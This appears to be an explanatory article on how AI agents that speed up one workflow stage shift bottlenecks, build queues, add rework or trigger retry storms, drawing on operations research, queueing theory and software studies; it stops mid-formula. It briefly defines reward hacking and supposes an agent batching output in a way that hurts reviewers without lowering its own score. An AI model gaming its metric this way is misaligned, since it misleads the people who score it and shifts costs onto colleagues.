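# AI agents that improve one stage of a workflow and create bottlenecks elsewhere

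## Pipelines, bottlenecks and local metrics

An AI agent that speeds up one stage of a workflow can leave the whole workflow a little faster, no faster, or slower. Military analysts wrote about this problem in the 1950s, and a bestselling novel about a factory made it famous in the 1980s. Most of the vocabulary for describing it comes from these sources.

A team produces documents in three stages: writing, review and release. It can write 8 drafts a day, review 10 and release 20. Then it hands the writing to an AI agent, which produces 24 drafts a day.

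This is a pipeline, a series of stages that each piece of work must pass through before it is finished. A stage's capacity is the most work it can process per unit of time. The capacities here were 8, 10 and 20 a day before the agent and are now 24, 10 and 20. End-to-end throughput is the number of finished, accepted pieces of work the pipeline produces per unit of time. If there is always more to write and every draft passes review, throughput equals the smallest capacity, which was 8 a day before the agent and is now 10. The stage that sets this limit is the bottleneck, which has moved from writing to review.

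So writing has tripled and the team finishes a quarter more. Of the 16 extra drafts a day, 2 get out. The other 14 pile up in front of the reviewers as work in progress, meaning work that has entered the pipeline and not yet left it. After ten working days the pile holds 140 drafts, and because the reviewers clear 10 a day, the newest draft will sit there for 14 working days. That wait adds directly to lead time, the time from a piece of work entering the pipeline to its leaving it finished. (Real work also arrives unevenly, so queues form even where there is capacity to spare; queueing theory has formulas for how long they get.)

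Drafts written per day is a local metric, meaning it measures only one stage. It rose from 8 to 24, but it doesn't measure the pile.

### An agent inside one stage

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a file editor, without a person directing each step. How much of the pipeline it deals with depends on how the team sets it up. The team gives the writing agent topics, source material and perhaps a style guide, and scores it on drafts per day. The agent controls what goes into a draft, how long the draft is and how soon the next one starts, but not the reviewers' working day. It has no information about the review queue unless someone connects it to the queue.

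Under that arrangement, 24 drafts a day is good performance. The drafts are real and may well be good, so this isn't reward hacking, where a system raises its score in a way its designers never intended, such as by splitting each draft into three.

Letting an agent read the queue may not help much if it is still scored on drafts, because it has no reason to use the information. Scoring it on finished documents gives it a reason, but that may not help much either if it can't see the queue.

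### Less, nothing, or worse

With slightly different starting numbers, the same jump in writing gives three different results for the team.

| Outcome for the whole pipeline | Writing capacity | Review capacity | Finished per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains less than the stage | 8 → 24 | 10 → 10 | 8 → 10 |
| Gains nothing | 12 → 24 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 |
| Gets worse | 8 → 24 | 10 → 7 | 8 → 7 |

When an agent speeds up the writing stage and the pipeline gains less than that stage does, writing was a real bottleneck, but another stage now limits the pipeline. If the pipeline gains nothing, writing was never the bottleneck. The capacities of the stages are enough to explain both results.

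The slowest stage limits a pipeline's output, so speeding up one of three stages cannot by itself reduce output. If output falls from 8 to 7 when writing gets faster, something other than writing speed has changed. Reviewers may now spend part of each day sorting the pile, or the drafts may be worse and more of them may fail.

The right response also differs by row. Removing the agent in the top row would reduce the team's output by 2 finished documents a day. Removing it in the middle row would not reduce output, though the agent may still be cheaper than the writers. In the bottom row, slowing the agent down could raise output.

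### Suboptimization

Operations research uses scientific methods to choose between courses of action. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953), the economist Charles Hitch complained that people in the field usually took the first plausible measure of success that came to mind. He argued that careful calculation with the wrong measure amounts to answering the wrong question.

*Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953), a lecture, developed the point. Roland McKean and Hitch both worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. McKean used "suboptimization" to mean choosing among a fairly narrow list of options at any level of an organisation below the top, though people now often use the word for the failure itself. Lower levels have to make these choices because nobody at the top can compare every option at once. The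 danger is that a department can become more efficient by its own test while the firm makes less money. McKean's examples include a production department that minimises cost per unit, a foreman who minimises rejects, and a government office that counts letters written per typist, which is very close to drafts per day.

McKean also explained why a department misses the damage. It feels its own costs directly but hardly notices those of other departments. A delivery department looking for the cheapest way to reach every customer within 48 hours might choose trucks, leaving the firm's other goods to travel in part-filled railway cars at a higher price. This is what economists call the gap between private and social cost, but within a single firm. Similarly, the writing agent's work takes up reviewers' time, but the agent bears little of that burden.

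*Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (Hitch, 1956) considers an analyst who designs wartime formations of escort ships and judges them by the chance of keeping enemy submarines from getting through. The surest way to score well is to keep all the ships in harbour. If that is ruled out, the best formation is a very dense screen of escorts. But denser screens mean fewer screens, so too little shipping may cross the Atlantic, which was the reason for having escorts. Hitch advised distrusting any measure that needs constraint after constraint to stop it giving absurd answers. A team that scores its agent on drafts per day, then adds a minimum length, then a ceiling on rejections, probably has reason to distrust its measure too.

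Hitch argued that people can usefully solve small problems without first solving the big one, if the measure they choose is consistent with the aims higher up. McKean's version, a good rule of thumb, is to use the test that top management would use if it had to examine that particular problem.

### *The Goal* and the theory of constraints

The novel *The Goal* (Goldratt and Cox, 1984) describes the same problem in a factory. Alex Rogo, who has three months to save a failing plant, boasts to Jonah, a physicist he once knew, that robots have brought a 36 percent improvement in one department. Jonah asks whether the plant ships even one more product a day as a result, and Rogo says he would have to check. The plant hasn't cut its payroll, because the workers moved to other jobs, and Rogo doesn't think inventories went down. Jonah concludes that the robots haven't made the plant more productive.

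Those questions are still a decent test for an agent. They also allow for a benefit that throughput doesn't measure, since an agent can help the team by lowering the wage bill without adding output.

In a later scene, a department has to make 100 parts in four hours. It makes 19 in the first hour, then 21, 28 and 32, and its workers are proud of meeting their quota. The welding robot next in line can handle 25 parts an hour. It runs short of parts in the first two hours and can't catch up in the last two, so it finishes only 90, and the order misses its truck.

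Goldratt's theory of constraints starts from the bottleneck, which Jonah defines as any resource whose capacity is equal to or less than the demand on it. A plant can have two bottlenecks, as Rogo's does, or none, if customers want less than each machine can make. The document team would have none if readers wanted only 6 documents a day, and neither faster writing nor faster review would then raise useful output.

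An hour lost at a bottleneck is an hour lost for the whole plant. In Rogo's accounts, one of the bottleneck machines costs $32.50 an hour. Jonah divides the plant's monthly operating expense of $1.6 million by the machine's 585 available hours and gets $2,735. The plant's controller later lowers this to $2,188 because a fifth of the products bypass the bottlenecks. Operating expense is a rough substitute for the plant's actual loss, which is the profit on products it fails to ship, but the accounts clearly understate the cost by a very large factor.

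The companion rule is that "an hour saved at a non-bottleneck is a mirage". Jonah explains it with two machines. Machine X, the bottleneck, needs all of its 600 hours a month to meet demand. Machine Y, which feeds it, needs only 450 of its 600. If Y runs for the other 150 hours, the extra parts pile up in front of X. Making Y faster only gives it more spare hours. The writing agent is in Y's position. At 24 drafts a day, it needs about 42 percent of its time to keep the reviewers fully supplied. Doubling its speed would cut that to 21 percent without increasing finished output.

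The rule that saving an hour at a non-bottleneck gains nothing holds only if the hour goes unused. In Goldratt and Cox's *The Goal*, Rogo's staff use idle hours by halving the batches at the non-bottlenecks. The extra machine set-ups cost nothing because the machines would otherwise stand idle, and the smaller batches shorten lead times. Similarly, if an agent frees up a writer who can review, the saved hours are useful because the writer can spend them reviewing.

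The book is weak evidence because it is fiction, and the introduction includes no data to support its claim that real plants have achieved such results. The argument rests on arithmetic, which is only as reliable as the assumption that work passes through fixed stages with fixed capacities.

### The five steps on the team's pipeline

The 2004 edition of the novel sets out five focusing steps for managing a constraint. The characters start saying "constraint" instead of "bottleneck" once they notice that a lack of customers can limit a plant, just as a machine can.

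The first step is to identify the constraint. For the team it is now review, where drafts are piling up. Rogo's staff also find theirs by looking for piles, because the plant's records are too inaccurate to calculate it from. But piles can have other causes. The staff later mistake a heap of parts at the milling machines for a new bottleneck, when their own priority rule is making the machinists work on other parts first. This step is easy to get wrong outside novels too. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rory Fenton argues for spending $2,000 on 500 bottles when a vaccine pilot needed only 5, because waiting for a cheaper supplier would have taken weeks. Fenton admits in a footnote that regulatory approval was the real hold-up, so the pilot could have waited for the cheaper bottles.

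The next step is to exploit the constraint, which means getting the most out of the capacity it already has. Rogo's plant keeps its bottleneck machines running during breaks and moves quality inspection ahead of them, so that they never work on defective parts. If the document team has one reviewer working an eight-hour day, each of the 10 reviews takes 48 minutes, and the team finishes one fewer document for every 48 minutes the reviewer spends in meetings or on drafts with broken links. An automatic check before review takes little effort by comparison.

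The next step, subordinating everything else to the constraint, is uncomfortable. The agent slows from 24 drafts a day to about 10. The workflow's output stays the same and the pile of drafts stops growing, but the agent's score drops by more than half. Anyone who judges the agent by that score will see a failure. Rogo's managers likewise worry that their "efficiencies" will fall when they no longer release material just to keep people busy.

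Fenton had this problem as head of monitoring at a nonprofit in rural Tanzania. The department's 25 data collectors ran eight surveys a year, but Fenton could analyse only three. Finding work for the collectors also took time away from analysis, which made the bottleneck worse. Fenton then set a limit on work in progress, under which no new survey could start until the analysis from two surveys earlier was complete. At first the number of surveys fell by two-thirds and field staff sat idle for months at a time, but Fenton says the number of reports went up "lots". Fenton estimates that adding a second analyst, for 5 percent of the department's budget, raised the number of reports by half. This is one manager's recollection, and the department also simplified its reports during this period, so the effect of the limit alone is unclear.

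Teams spend money to elevate the constraint, which means adding capacity to it, only at step four. Rogo's plant brings old machines back into service. The document team could train a former writer to review. If review rises from 10 to 16 documents a day and the agent speeds up to match, the team finishes 16. If review rises to 24, the team finishes only 20, because release has become the constraint.

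Step five is to return to step one whenever the constraint moves, and to keep inertia from becoming the new constraint. Out of habit, Rogo's staff keep the two old bottlenecks running at all times even after customer demand has become the limit, by issuing orders for stock. About a fifth of the load on those machines is for products that no customer has asked for. The document team could make a similar mistake by leaving the agent capped at 10 drafts a day. That cap made sense while the reviewers could handle 10, but once the team can review 24 and release 20, it makes writing the bottleneck again and holds output at 10.

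## Why speeding up one stage may not raise output

When the document team tripled its writing capacity, output rose only from 8 to 10 documents a day, because a workflow's output equals the capacity of its slowest stage. *Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) builds a small mathematical theory on that one assumption. The paper is about cybersecurity teams, where software flags possible attacks and people investigate them, but the theorems hold for any list of stages.

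### When output rises

Write c(v) for the capacity of stage v. Throughput is then

T = min c(v), taken over all the stages.

The bottleneck set B contains every stage whose capacity equals T. There can be more than one. AI multiplies the capacity of each stage by a factor α(v), which is 1 for a stage it doesn't touch and more than 1 for a stage it speeds up. The new throughput is T′ = min α(v)·c(v). Phetmanee proves two results about it:

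- T′ = T exactly when at least one stage in B has α(v) = 1.
- T′ > T exactly when every stage in B has α(v) > 1.

Output rises if every original bottleneck improves, and otherwise stays the same. An unimproved bottleneck still has capacity T, the original output, so output can't rise above T. It can't fall below T either, because no stage got slower. If every bottleneck improves, all stages have capacity above T, so output rises.

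When several stages are tied for slowest, output rises only if every one of them speeds up. Suppose writing and review can each handle 10 documents a day and release can handle 20. If an agent raises writing capacity to 24, output stays at 10 because review can't handle more. A tool that speeds up only review doesn't raise output either, because writing is still limited to 10. Using both tools would raise output, but a team that tried them one at a time and counted finished documents would see no gain from either and reject both.

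These theorems establish when output rises, but not by how much. When there is a single bottleneck, speeding it up can raise output only to the capacity of the next-slowest stage, so the document team got its entire gain from the first 25 percent of extra writing speed.

Phetmanee also considers stages that AI can't speed up, such as decisions that a person has to make. Throughput can't exceed the smallest capacity among those stages, and speeding up all the other stages enough will raise it to that limit. If the team requires people to review and release documents, and they can review 10 a day and release 20, the limit is 10 a day, which the team has already reached with the writing agent. Phetmanee acknowledges that a completely fixed human stage is an idealisation. If a tool made the reviewers 50 percent faster, the limit would be 15.

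The theorems assume that speeding up one stage doesn't affect the other stages. Phetmanee therefore finds a decline in output only in a separate model, where alerts become less accurate as their number grows.

### The queue in front of review

Output stays at 10 a day, but the review backlog grows by 14 drafts a day. After 20 working days, 280 drafts are waiting, and the newest will wait 28 working days for review. Clearing the backlog would take that long even if the team switched the agent off.

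*Lecture Notes 4AB00*, a course text on manufacturing from Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a production line with two machines. The first machine takes two hours per job and the second takes three. If a new job starts every three hours, each job takes five hours to finish. If a new job starts every two hours, the first job takes five hours, and each later job takes an hour longer than the one before it. In both cases, the line finishes one job every three hours.

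The amount of waiting work and the length of the wait are tied together by Little's law:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of items in the system, λ (lambda) is the average number arriving per unit of time, and W is the average time an item spends there. John Little published a proof in 1961 and a much simpler one in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011). Suppose a pipeline is empty at the start and end of a period of t days, and N drafts arrive in between. Let A be the total time the drafts spend inside, so that a draft that stays three days adds three draft-days. The average number inside (L) is A/t, the arrival rate (λ) is N/t, and the average stay (W) is A/N. Multiplying the last two gives A/t, so L = λW. Little explains that the law is true because an item in a queue is also waiting, so the same total measures both the number of items and their waiting time.

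Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, give the example of a student who gets 50 emails a day that need an answer and has 150 unanswered on average. Dividing 150 by 50 gives an average reply time of three days, without timing any emails. The law doesn't depend on how many people are answering, how long each reply takes to write or what order they work in. It also holds separately for each class of item, such as urgent drafts and ordinary ones.

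For the document team, the law means that limiting work in progress also limits lead time. If review holds output at 10 drafts a day and the pipeline contains 30, the average lead time is three days. Cutting that to two days without raising output requires reducing the pipeline to 20 drafts. Fenton's limit on unfinished surveys directly restricted work in progress.

People usually apply Little's law to a steady flow, but here 24 drafts arrive each day and only 10 leave. Little's later paper gives a version that is exact over any finite period, but its W includes only the waiting that has happened by the end of that period. Over the agent's first 20 days, the average queue is 140 drafts and 24 arrive a day, so W is 5.8 days. Those same 480 drafts will eventually wait 14 days on average, so a manager who saw only the 5.8-day figure would badly underestimate the problem. Little says explicitly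 that this version is for measuring the past, not for forecasting.

### Waiting with capacity to spare

If drafts arrived like clockwork and every review took 48 minutes, a team writing 9 drafts a day would have no queue at all. In practice some drafts arrive close together and some reviews drag on. The standard model of this has one reviewer, drafts arriving at random at an average rate λ, and review times that vary randomly (with an exponential distribution) around an average of 1/μ, where μ is the reviewer's capacity. The average time a draft spends at review, including the review itself, is

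W = 1/(μ − λ)

*Lecture Notes 4AB00* derives this formula from a balance. Let p(n) be the share of time that n drafts are at review. In the long run, the number of drafts must rise from n − 1 to n as often as it falls from n to n − 1, so λ·p(n − 1) = μ·p(n). Each share is therefore λ/μ times the one before it, and this ratio is the utilization u, the fraction of the reviewer's capacity in use. Summing the series gives an average of u/(1 − u) drafts at review. By Little's law, dividing that average by λ gives the formula.

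With a capacity of 10 a day, it produces these figures:

| Drafts arriving per day | Utilization | Average drafts at review | Average days at review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 |

Going from 8 to 9.5 drafts a day raises output by 19 percent, but each draft then spends four times as long at the review stage. Readers who need a document quickly are worse off.

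If the agent averages exactly 10 drafts a day, the formula has no finite answer, and with any randomness the pile grows without limit. To prevent this, the agent has to average somewhat fewer than 10 a day, or start a new draft only when a reviewer finishes one, which caps the pile.

Limiting how much work can wait between two stages shortens delays but can reduce output. The Eindhoven notes give an example in which a machine that averages 21 minutes per job feeds one that averages 20. Both times vary randomly. With unlimited room between the machines, a job spends an average of 420 minutes waiting for and going through the second one. With room for only two jobs, that drops to 49 minutes, but output falls by 18 percent because the first machine sometimes has to stop and the second sometimes runs out of work. Most teams would probably choose a higher limit.

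Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, found the same dependence on spare capacity in a discrete-event simulation, a computer model that steps a system from one event to the next. It simulates a team of eight software developers for a year. Developers start a new change as soon as they finish the last one, so faster coding sends more changes to review. Lead time fell by 13 percent where reviewers had capacity to spare. Elsewhere it rose, sharply so once reviewers had no spare capacity. The simulation also lets AI-written code differ in size, defects and the effort it takes to review, so queueing isn't the only cause of the changes in lead time. These results follow from the model's assumptions and were not measured on real teams.

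#### Bursty arrivals

Utilization is only part of what determines the wait. Kingman's approximation, named after the mathematician John Kingman, covers arrivals and reviews with any amount of variation:

average wait ≈ s × u/(1 − u) × (Ca² + Cs²)/2

Here s is the average review time and u is utilization, as before. Ca² measures how irregular the arrivals are. It is the variance of the gaps between arrivals divided by the square of the average gap, so it is 0 for evenly spaced arrivals and 1 for the random arrivals in the table. Cs² is the same measure for review times. *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, a set of lecture slides from the Technion in Israel, gives this as the Allen-Cunneen formula. It is exact for random arrivals with any distribution of review times, and for other arrivals it becomes more accurate as utilization approaches 1.

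If 8 drafts arrive a day and a review takes 0.1 days on average, utilization is 0.8. With both variability terms at 1, the wait is 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 0.4 days. Adding 0.1 days for the review itself gives the half day in the table. If Ca² rises to 5, the wait becomes 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2 days, three times as long, even though the agent writes as many drafts as before and the reviewer is no busier.

An agent could easily make arrivals at the next stage more variable by handing over its work in batches. If batches of random size arrive at random times and average three drafts each, Ca², the squared coefficient of variation of the times between arrivals, is about 5. Batching doesn't change the number of drafts per day, so it doesn't affect the agent's score.

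Reviewers can cause the same trouble if they use AI too. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a human team that handles some tasks by hand and some with AI help. The AI lowers the average human time per task, but a few tasks go wrong and take far longer, so the average wait across the workflow rises. Kingman's formula shows how this can happen. If the average review drops from 0.1 to 0.09 days while Cs² rises from 1 to 5, then at 8 drafts a day utilization falls to 0.72, but the wait rises from 0.4 to about 0.7 days.

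### Amdahl's law

People often explain disappointing results from AI with a different formula, Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe the limits of parallel computing. If a stage takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies it to chip design. If one stage takes 20 percent of the time and AI makes it 20 times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster. Making that stage instantaneous would give 1.25.

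Amdahl's law describes how long one item takes, while the minimum-capacity model describes how many items are finished, so the two can give quite different results for the same agent. With one person staffing each stage of the document pipeline for eight hours a day, a draft takes 60 minutes to write, 48 to review and 24 to release, or 132 minutes in all. The agent cuts writing to 20 minutes and the total to 92, which is 1.43 times faster if the draft never waits in a queue. Output rises by a factor of only 1.25, and when the agent runs at full speed, queues cause the actual lead time to grow to weeks.

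Suppose instead that one person does all three jobs in turn. That person finishes 3.6 documents a day without the agent and 5.2 with it, so output rises by the full 43 percent that Amdahl's law predicts. The person uses the time saved on writing to review and release more documents. In the team, the writer has idle time but doesn't help the reviewer. How closely output follows either formula therefore depends on whether people can move between stages.

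Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen strictly one after another. Wang points out that steps in real workflows overlap and compete for the same resources. If two checks run side by side and the slower one takes a week, finishing the other in an hour does not shorten the total time.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to human effort, treating the share of a task that is new and needs human thought as the part that no number of agents can speed up. If that share is a fifth, the whole task can never be done more than five times as fast. The paper also mentions Gustafson's law, the classic counterpoint that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems instead of doing the old ones faster. For agents, this would mean doing more routine work in the same time. That helps the document team only if the extra work doesn't need the reviewers.

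### Work that isn't a line

A common objection is that knowledge work doesn't look like a factory line. In the blog post *TBM 427*, cutlefish complains about the claim, made on slides, that "the bottleneck has moved" from coding to somewhere else. In cutlefish's view, product development "rarely has one obvious clogged pipe". People learn, decide and change direction as they work, the constraints affect one another, and a visible backlog is often a symptom of another problem. The post is based on experience and offers no data, but many people who have worked on product teams will recognize the description.

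Some of the theory applies even when the stages don't form a line. Phetmanee's proofs never use the order of the stages. Loops make the bottleneck harder to spot, but *Lecture Notes 4AB00* shows how to find it in networks with branches and loops. It calculates how much work reaches each station, including work that comes back, and then identifies the station with the highest utilization. One of its examples has four stations, with some jobs skipping ahead and some returning to an earlier station. The busiest station limits the whole network to 0.37 jobs an hour. However fast that station becomes, output can rise by only 29 percent before the next one reaches capacity.

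When several stages are near their limits, looking for a single bottleneck isn't very useful. If three stages can handle 10, 10.5 and 11 documents a day, an ordinary week of illness or difficult drafts will change which one is slowest. Doubling the first stage's capacity raises output by only 5 percent, because the second stage then limits it to 10.5. Adding capacity can also shorten the time each document takes without raising output. Suppose 9.5 documents a day pass through two stages that can each handle 10. By the single-server formula, a document spends an average of two days at each stage. Doubling the capacity of one stage leaves output at 9.5 but cuts the total time from four days to about two.

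Speeding up a stage that isn't the bottleneck can sometimes raise output. The rule that it can't assumes either that work moves at perfectly regular intervals or that there is plenty of room for it to pile up between stages. Neither is true when task times vary and a writer can't start a new draft until the reviewer has taken the last one. The Eindhoven notes give a formula for this case, in which two machines have no storage between them. With writing at 12 drafts a day and review at 10, the pair finishes about 7.3 a day. Raising writing to 24 increases that to about 8.9, even though review was already the slower stage, because the reviewer spends less time waiting for drafts. Phetmanee warns that almost none of the paper's proofs carry over to settings with randomness, but the ceiling does hold here, since no writing speed gets the pair above 10 a day. For documents, the exception is probably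 small because drafts are easy to store.

Little's law holds for any order of work, but changing priorities can change the capacities. If managers keep moving reviewers onto other projects, 10 reviews a day is only an average, and the queue will be longer than it would be at a steady 10. The limit may also be a rule. Cutlefish notes that Goldratt's later work often found the constraint in policy or coordination rather than in a machine. If the document team decided that half its drafts were routine enough to skip review, it could send out 10 reviewed and 10 unreviewed documents a day, the most that release can handle. Output would double without anyone reviewing faster, but the unreviewed documents might not be good.

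The most reliable of these conclusions are that output has a ceiling and that work piles up when it keeps arriving faster than a stage can clear it. The prediction of exactly zero gain is much more fragile, since it requires fixed capacities, people who stay at their own stage and a bottleneck that doesn't move. Partial gains do occur in practice. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites an estimate by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that autonomous coding agents raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180 percent and software releases by 30 percent. The bottleneck may have moved downstream, as it did for the document team, or developers may have spent some of the time they saved on review and testing. Those two figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

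## How a local gain can lower output or move delay to others

If output falls after an agent speeds up one stage, the agent must also have affected another stage, and simply sending that stage more work isn't enough to cause a fall. Phetmanee proves this for a team that investigates security alerts. Suppose λ alerts arrive each day, the investigators can handle c of them, and a fixed share f are false alarms. The number of real threats the team finds each day is

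U = (1 − f) × min(λ, c)

Once alerts arrive faster than the team can investigate them (λ > c), a further increase in λ doesn't change the number of real threats found. If the team can investigate 10 alerts a day and a fifth are false, it finds 8 real threats a day, whether 12 alerts arrive or 1,200. Under these assumptions, useful output levels off and never declines, contrary to the frequent claim in the field that more alerts lead to fewer useful results.

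Phetmanee assumes that precision, the share of alerts that are real, falls as alert volume rises. When volume λ exceeds the investigators' capacity c, useful output is p(λ) × c, where p(λ) is precision, so output falls whenever precision does. If a team can investigate 10 alerts a day, and precision is 80 percent at 12 alerts a day but 60 percent at 24, the team finds 8 real threats a day at the lower volume and 6 at the higher. This could easily happen if a detector produces more alerts by reacting to weaker signs of trouble. But the result assumes that investigators take alerts as they come. If each alert had a reliable score and investigators always took the strongest 10, the additional weak alerts would not reduce output.

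### Rework

In Phetmanee's model, a false alarm takes up an investigator's time once and then disappears. A draft that fails review usually comes back as rework. Suppose every review has the same chance p of passing a draft, whether the draft is new or corrected. On average, a draft then needs

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

reviews, so reviewers who handle 10 items a day can finish at most 10p documents.

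| New drafts per day | Pass rate | Reviews they need per day | Finished per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 8.9 | 8 |
| 24 | 90% | 26.7 | 9 |
| 24 | 80% | 30 | 8 |
| 24 | 60% | 40 | 6 |

Before the agent, the document team writes 8 drafts a day, which need 8.9 reviews. The reviewers can do 10, so all 8 drafts are finished. If the agent writes 24 drafts a day and only 60 percent of reviews end in a pass, the reviewers do 10 reviews and finish 6 drafts. Output falls by a quarter even though the number of drafts written has tripled. The pass rate would have to be 80 percent for output to stay at 8.

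Slowing the agent down would shrink the backlog of drafts awaiting review, but it would recover any of the lost output only if the drafts also got better. At a 60 percent pass rate, each finished document takes an average of 1.67 reviews, so reviewers who can do 10 reviews a day can finish at most 6 documents, however fast the agent writes.

The table leaves out the time it takes to correct a draft. If correcting a draft took the original writers as long as writing a new one, they could have finished only 7.2 documents a day, and the agent would break even at 72 percent.

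In a blog post on software delivery, Nygard describes the same loop with coding agents. Automated checks reject a faulty change, an agent fixes it, and the checks run again. Nygard calls this extra load "failure demand". The checks may not have enough capacity to handle it, even though the agent has capacity to make the repair.

#### Errors that get past review

Other errors get past the reviewer and come back later as complaints or repairs. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo count this time as well. The human time that an AI-assisted task takes, on average, is

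review time + (chance of an escaped error × repair time)

AI saves the team time only if reviewing its output and repairing the errors that escape review take less time, on average, than doing the task by hand. In one illustration, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, review takes 30 minutes and there is a 15 percent chance that an error escapes, which brings the average total to 51 minutes. This implies that each repair takes about 2 hours 20 minutes. At that repair time, using AI would take longer than doing the work by hand if the chance of an escaped error rose above about 21 percent.

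A small time saving per task can still let an overloaded team keep up, if enough of the work goes through AI. According to the paper's formula, if tasks arrive 10 percent faster than the team can do them by hand, about 61 percent of them must go through AI before the queue stops growing.

Bartolucci and Vivo warn that these calculations are only as accurate as the record of repairs. If customers or another department deal with the errors, the AI route will seem to take less work than it does, because the team hasn't counted theirs.

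#### Does quality fall as volume rises?

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's open-source projects before and after June 2021, when GitHub released a preview of its AI coding assistant, Copilot. The preview officially supported only some programming languages, so projects in other languages served as a comparison group. Projects in the supported languages received 4.3 percent more pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review. For a given number of pull requests, contributors made 2.4 percent more changes after submitting them. This suggests lower initial quality, but the increase is far smaller than the drop from 90 to 60 percent in the example. The 2021 Copilot only suggested code to people as they wrote it, so the figure may not apply to agents.

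Later research has produced mixed findings. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites one study that linked AI adoption to more rework and review, and another that found no significant difference in later maintenance.

Xu and colleagues recount that the project behind curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after a flood of AI-written reports had used up reviewers' attention without producing anything they could act on. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on the curl maintainer's blog, reported that by April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but about 15 or 16 percent of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood. The share of valid reports can therefore recover while volume is still rising, but the maintainers still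 have about twice as many reports to read.

### Shared people and machines

Two stages share capacity if the same person works at both. Suppose the document team's reviewer also handles releases. A review takes 48 minutes and a release takes 24, so the reviewer can handle 6.7 documents in an eight-hour day. The writers send 6 drafts a day, and the reviewer releases all 6.

Then an agent starts sending 24. If the reviewer always clears waiting drafts before turning to releases, reviewing takes up the whole day. The reviewer completes 10 reviews, up from 6, and releases nothing. Drafts written and reviews completed have both gone up, and output has gone from 6 to zero. The cure is to release reviewed documents before starting new reviews, which brings output back to 6.7. (Laboratories can run into the same conflict when two tasks share a reactor.)

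Few people would neglect releases that completely, but Xu and colleagues found a milder shift of this kind. Core contributors, the quarter who had made the most commits before the Copilot preview, made 19 percent fewer commits after it and reviewed 6.5 percent more pull requests. The least active quarter made 43.5 percent more commits. Experienced people seem to have spent more of their time checking newcomers' work and less doing their own.

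Even so, total commits per project rose by 4.1 percent. The evidence for extra reviewing is statistically weaker than the evidence for lost commits, and 6.5 percent more reviews may not be enough to explain a 19 percent drop in commits. The study inferred exposure to Copilot from programming languages and didn't observe who used it.

### Full queues

In a single line, a faster writer can't lower output, even when limited storage can force a stage to stop, because every draft still reaches the reviewer at least as early as before. Phetmanee's model leaves out storage limits, but the paper cites older work on lines that have them, including Buzacott and Shanthikumar's *Stochastic Models of Manufacturing Systems* (1993).

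A full queue can lower output when the blocked stage also supplies work to someone else. Suppose one reviewer handles technical documents and another handles legal ones. Each can review 5 drafts a day, and their shared queue holds up to 20. When people write 4 drafts of each kind a day, the reviewers finish all 8. An agent then writes 24 drafts a day, in a fixed pattern of three technical drafts to one legal draft.

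Technical drafts fill the queue in under two days. The agent can then hand over a draft only when another leaves the queue. The technical reviewer reviews 5 a day, so the agent completes 5 technical drafts and only 1.7 legal ones. Output falls from 8 to 6.7 a day, and the legal reviewer is idle two-thirds of the time while the agent waits to hand over technical drafts. A separate limit for each kind of draft prevents this, as long as the agent can skip a kind whose queue is full.

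### Retries

Software often resends a request if no answer arrives in time. This helps when a single request is lost, but the repeated requests can keep an overloaded service overloaded.

Suppose a service that checks documents can handle 100 requests a second, and agents send it 80. A brief fault lets a queue build up, and answers start arriving after the agents have stopped waiting. If the agents send every request three times, the service receives 240 a second, so the queue keeps growing after the fault is over. The service handled 80 original requests a second before the fault, but with three attempts per request, the agents would have to send fewer than about 33 for it to clear the queue.

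Brooker (2021) points out in a blog post that throughput looks great in this state. The service completes plenty of work, but its clients have stopped waiting for the results, so its goodput (its output of useful work) is zero.

*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes an early case of congestion collapse. In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, dropped from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In this type of collapse, computers send the same data several times, and the copies use up most of the network's capacity.

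Engineers now call such events metastable failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, defines one as a "self-sustaining congestive collapse" that continues after the original stress has gone. It describes these failures as rare, and hard to find by testing because there are so many combinations of conditions to try.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) and identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. In over 55 percent of cases, engineers reduced the load directly, for example by dropping requests. Many of the reports gave little detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement about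 which failures counted.

Huang and colleagues also show how a local improvement can set up such a failure. In their example, a database can handle 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, which stores ready answers and handles 90 percent of requests, so the system can now serve 3,000 a second. But the system depends on the cache to sustain that load. If the cache fails at that point, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

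AI agents can also overload a service without retries. Nygard notes that GitHub has blamed its poor availability on the growth of development by agents.

### Reviewers under pressure

The calculations so far have given each reviewer a fixed speed and a fixed standard. People change both when work piles up. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who glances at an AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and examines it properly only if that chance is above a threshold:

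π* = θ / (κK)

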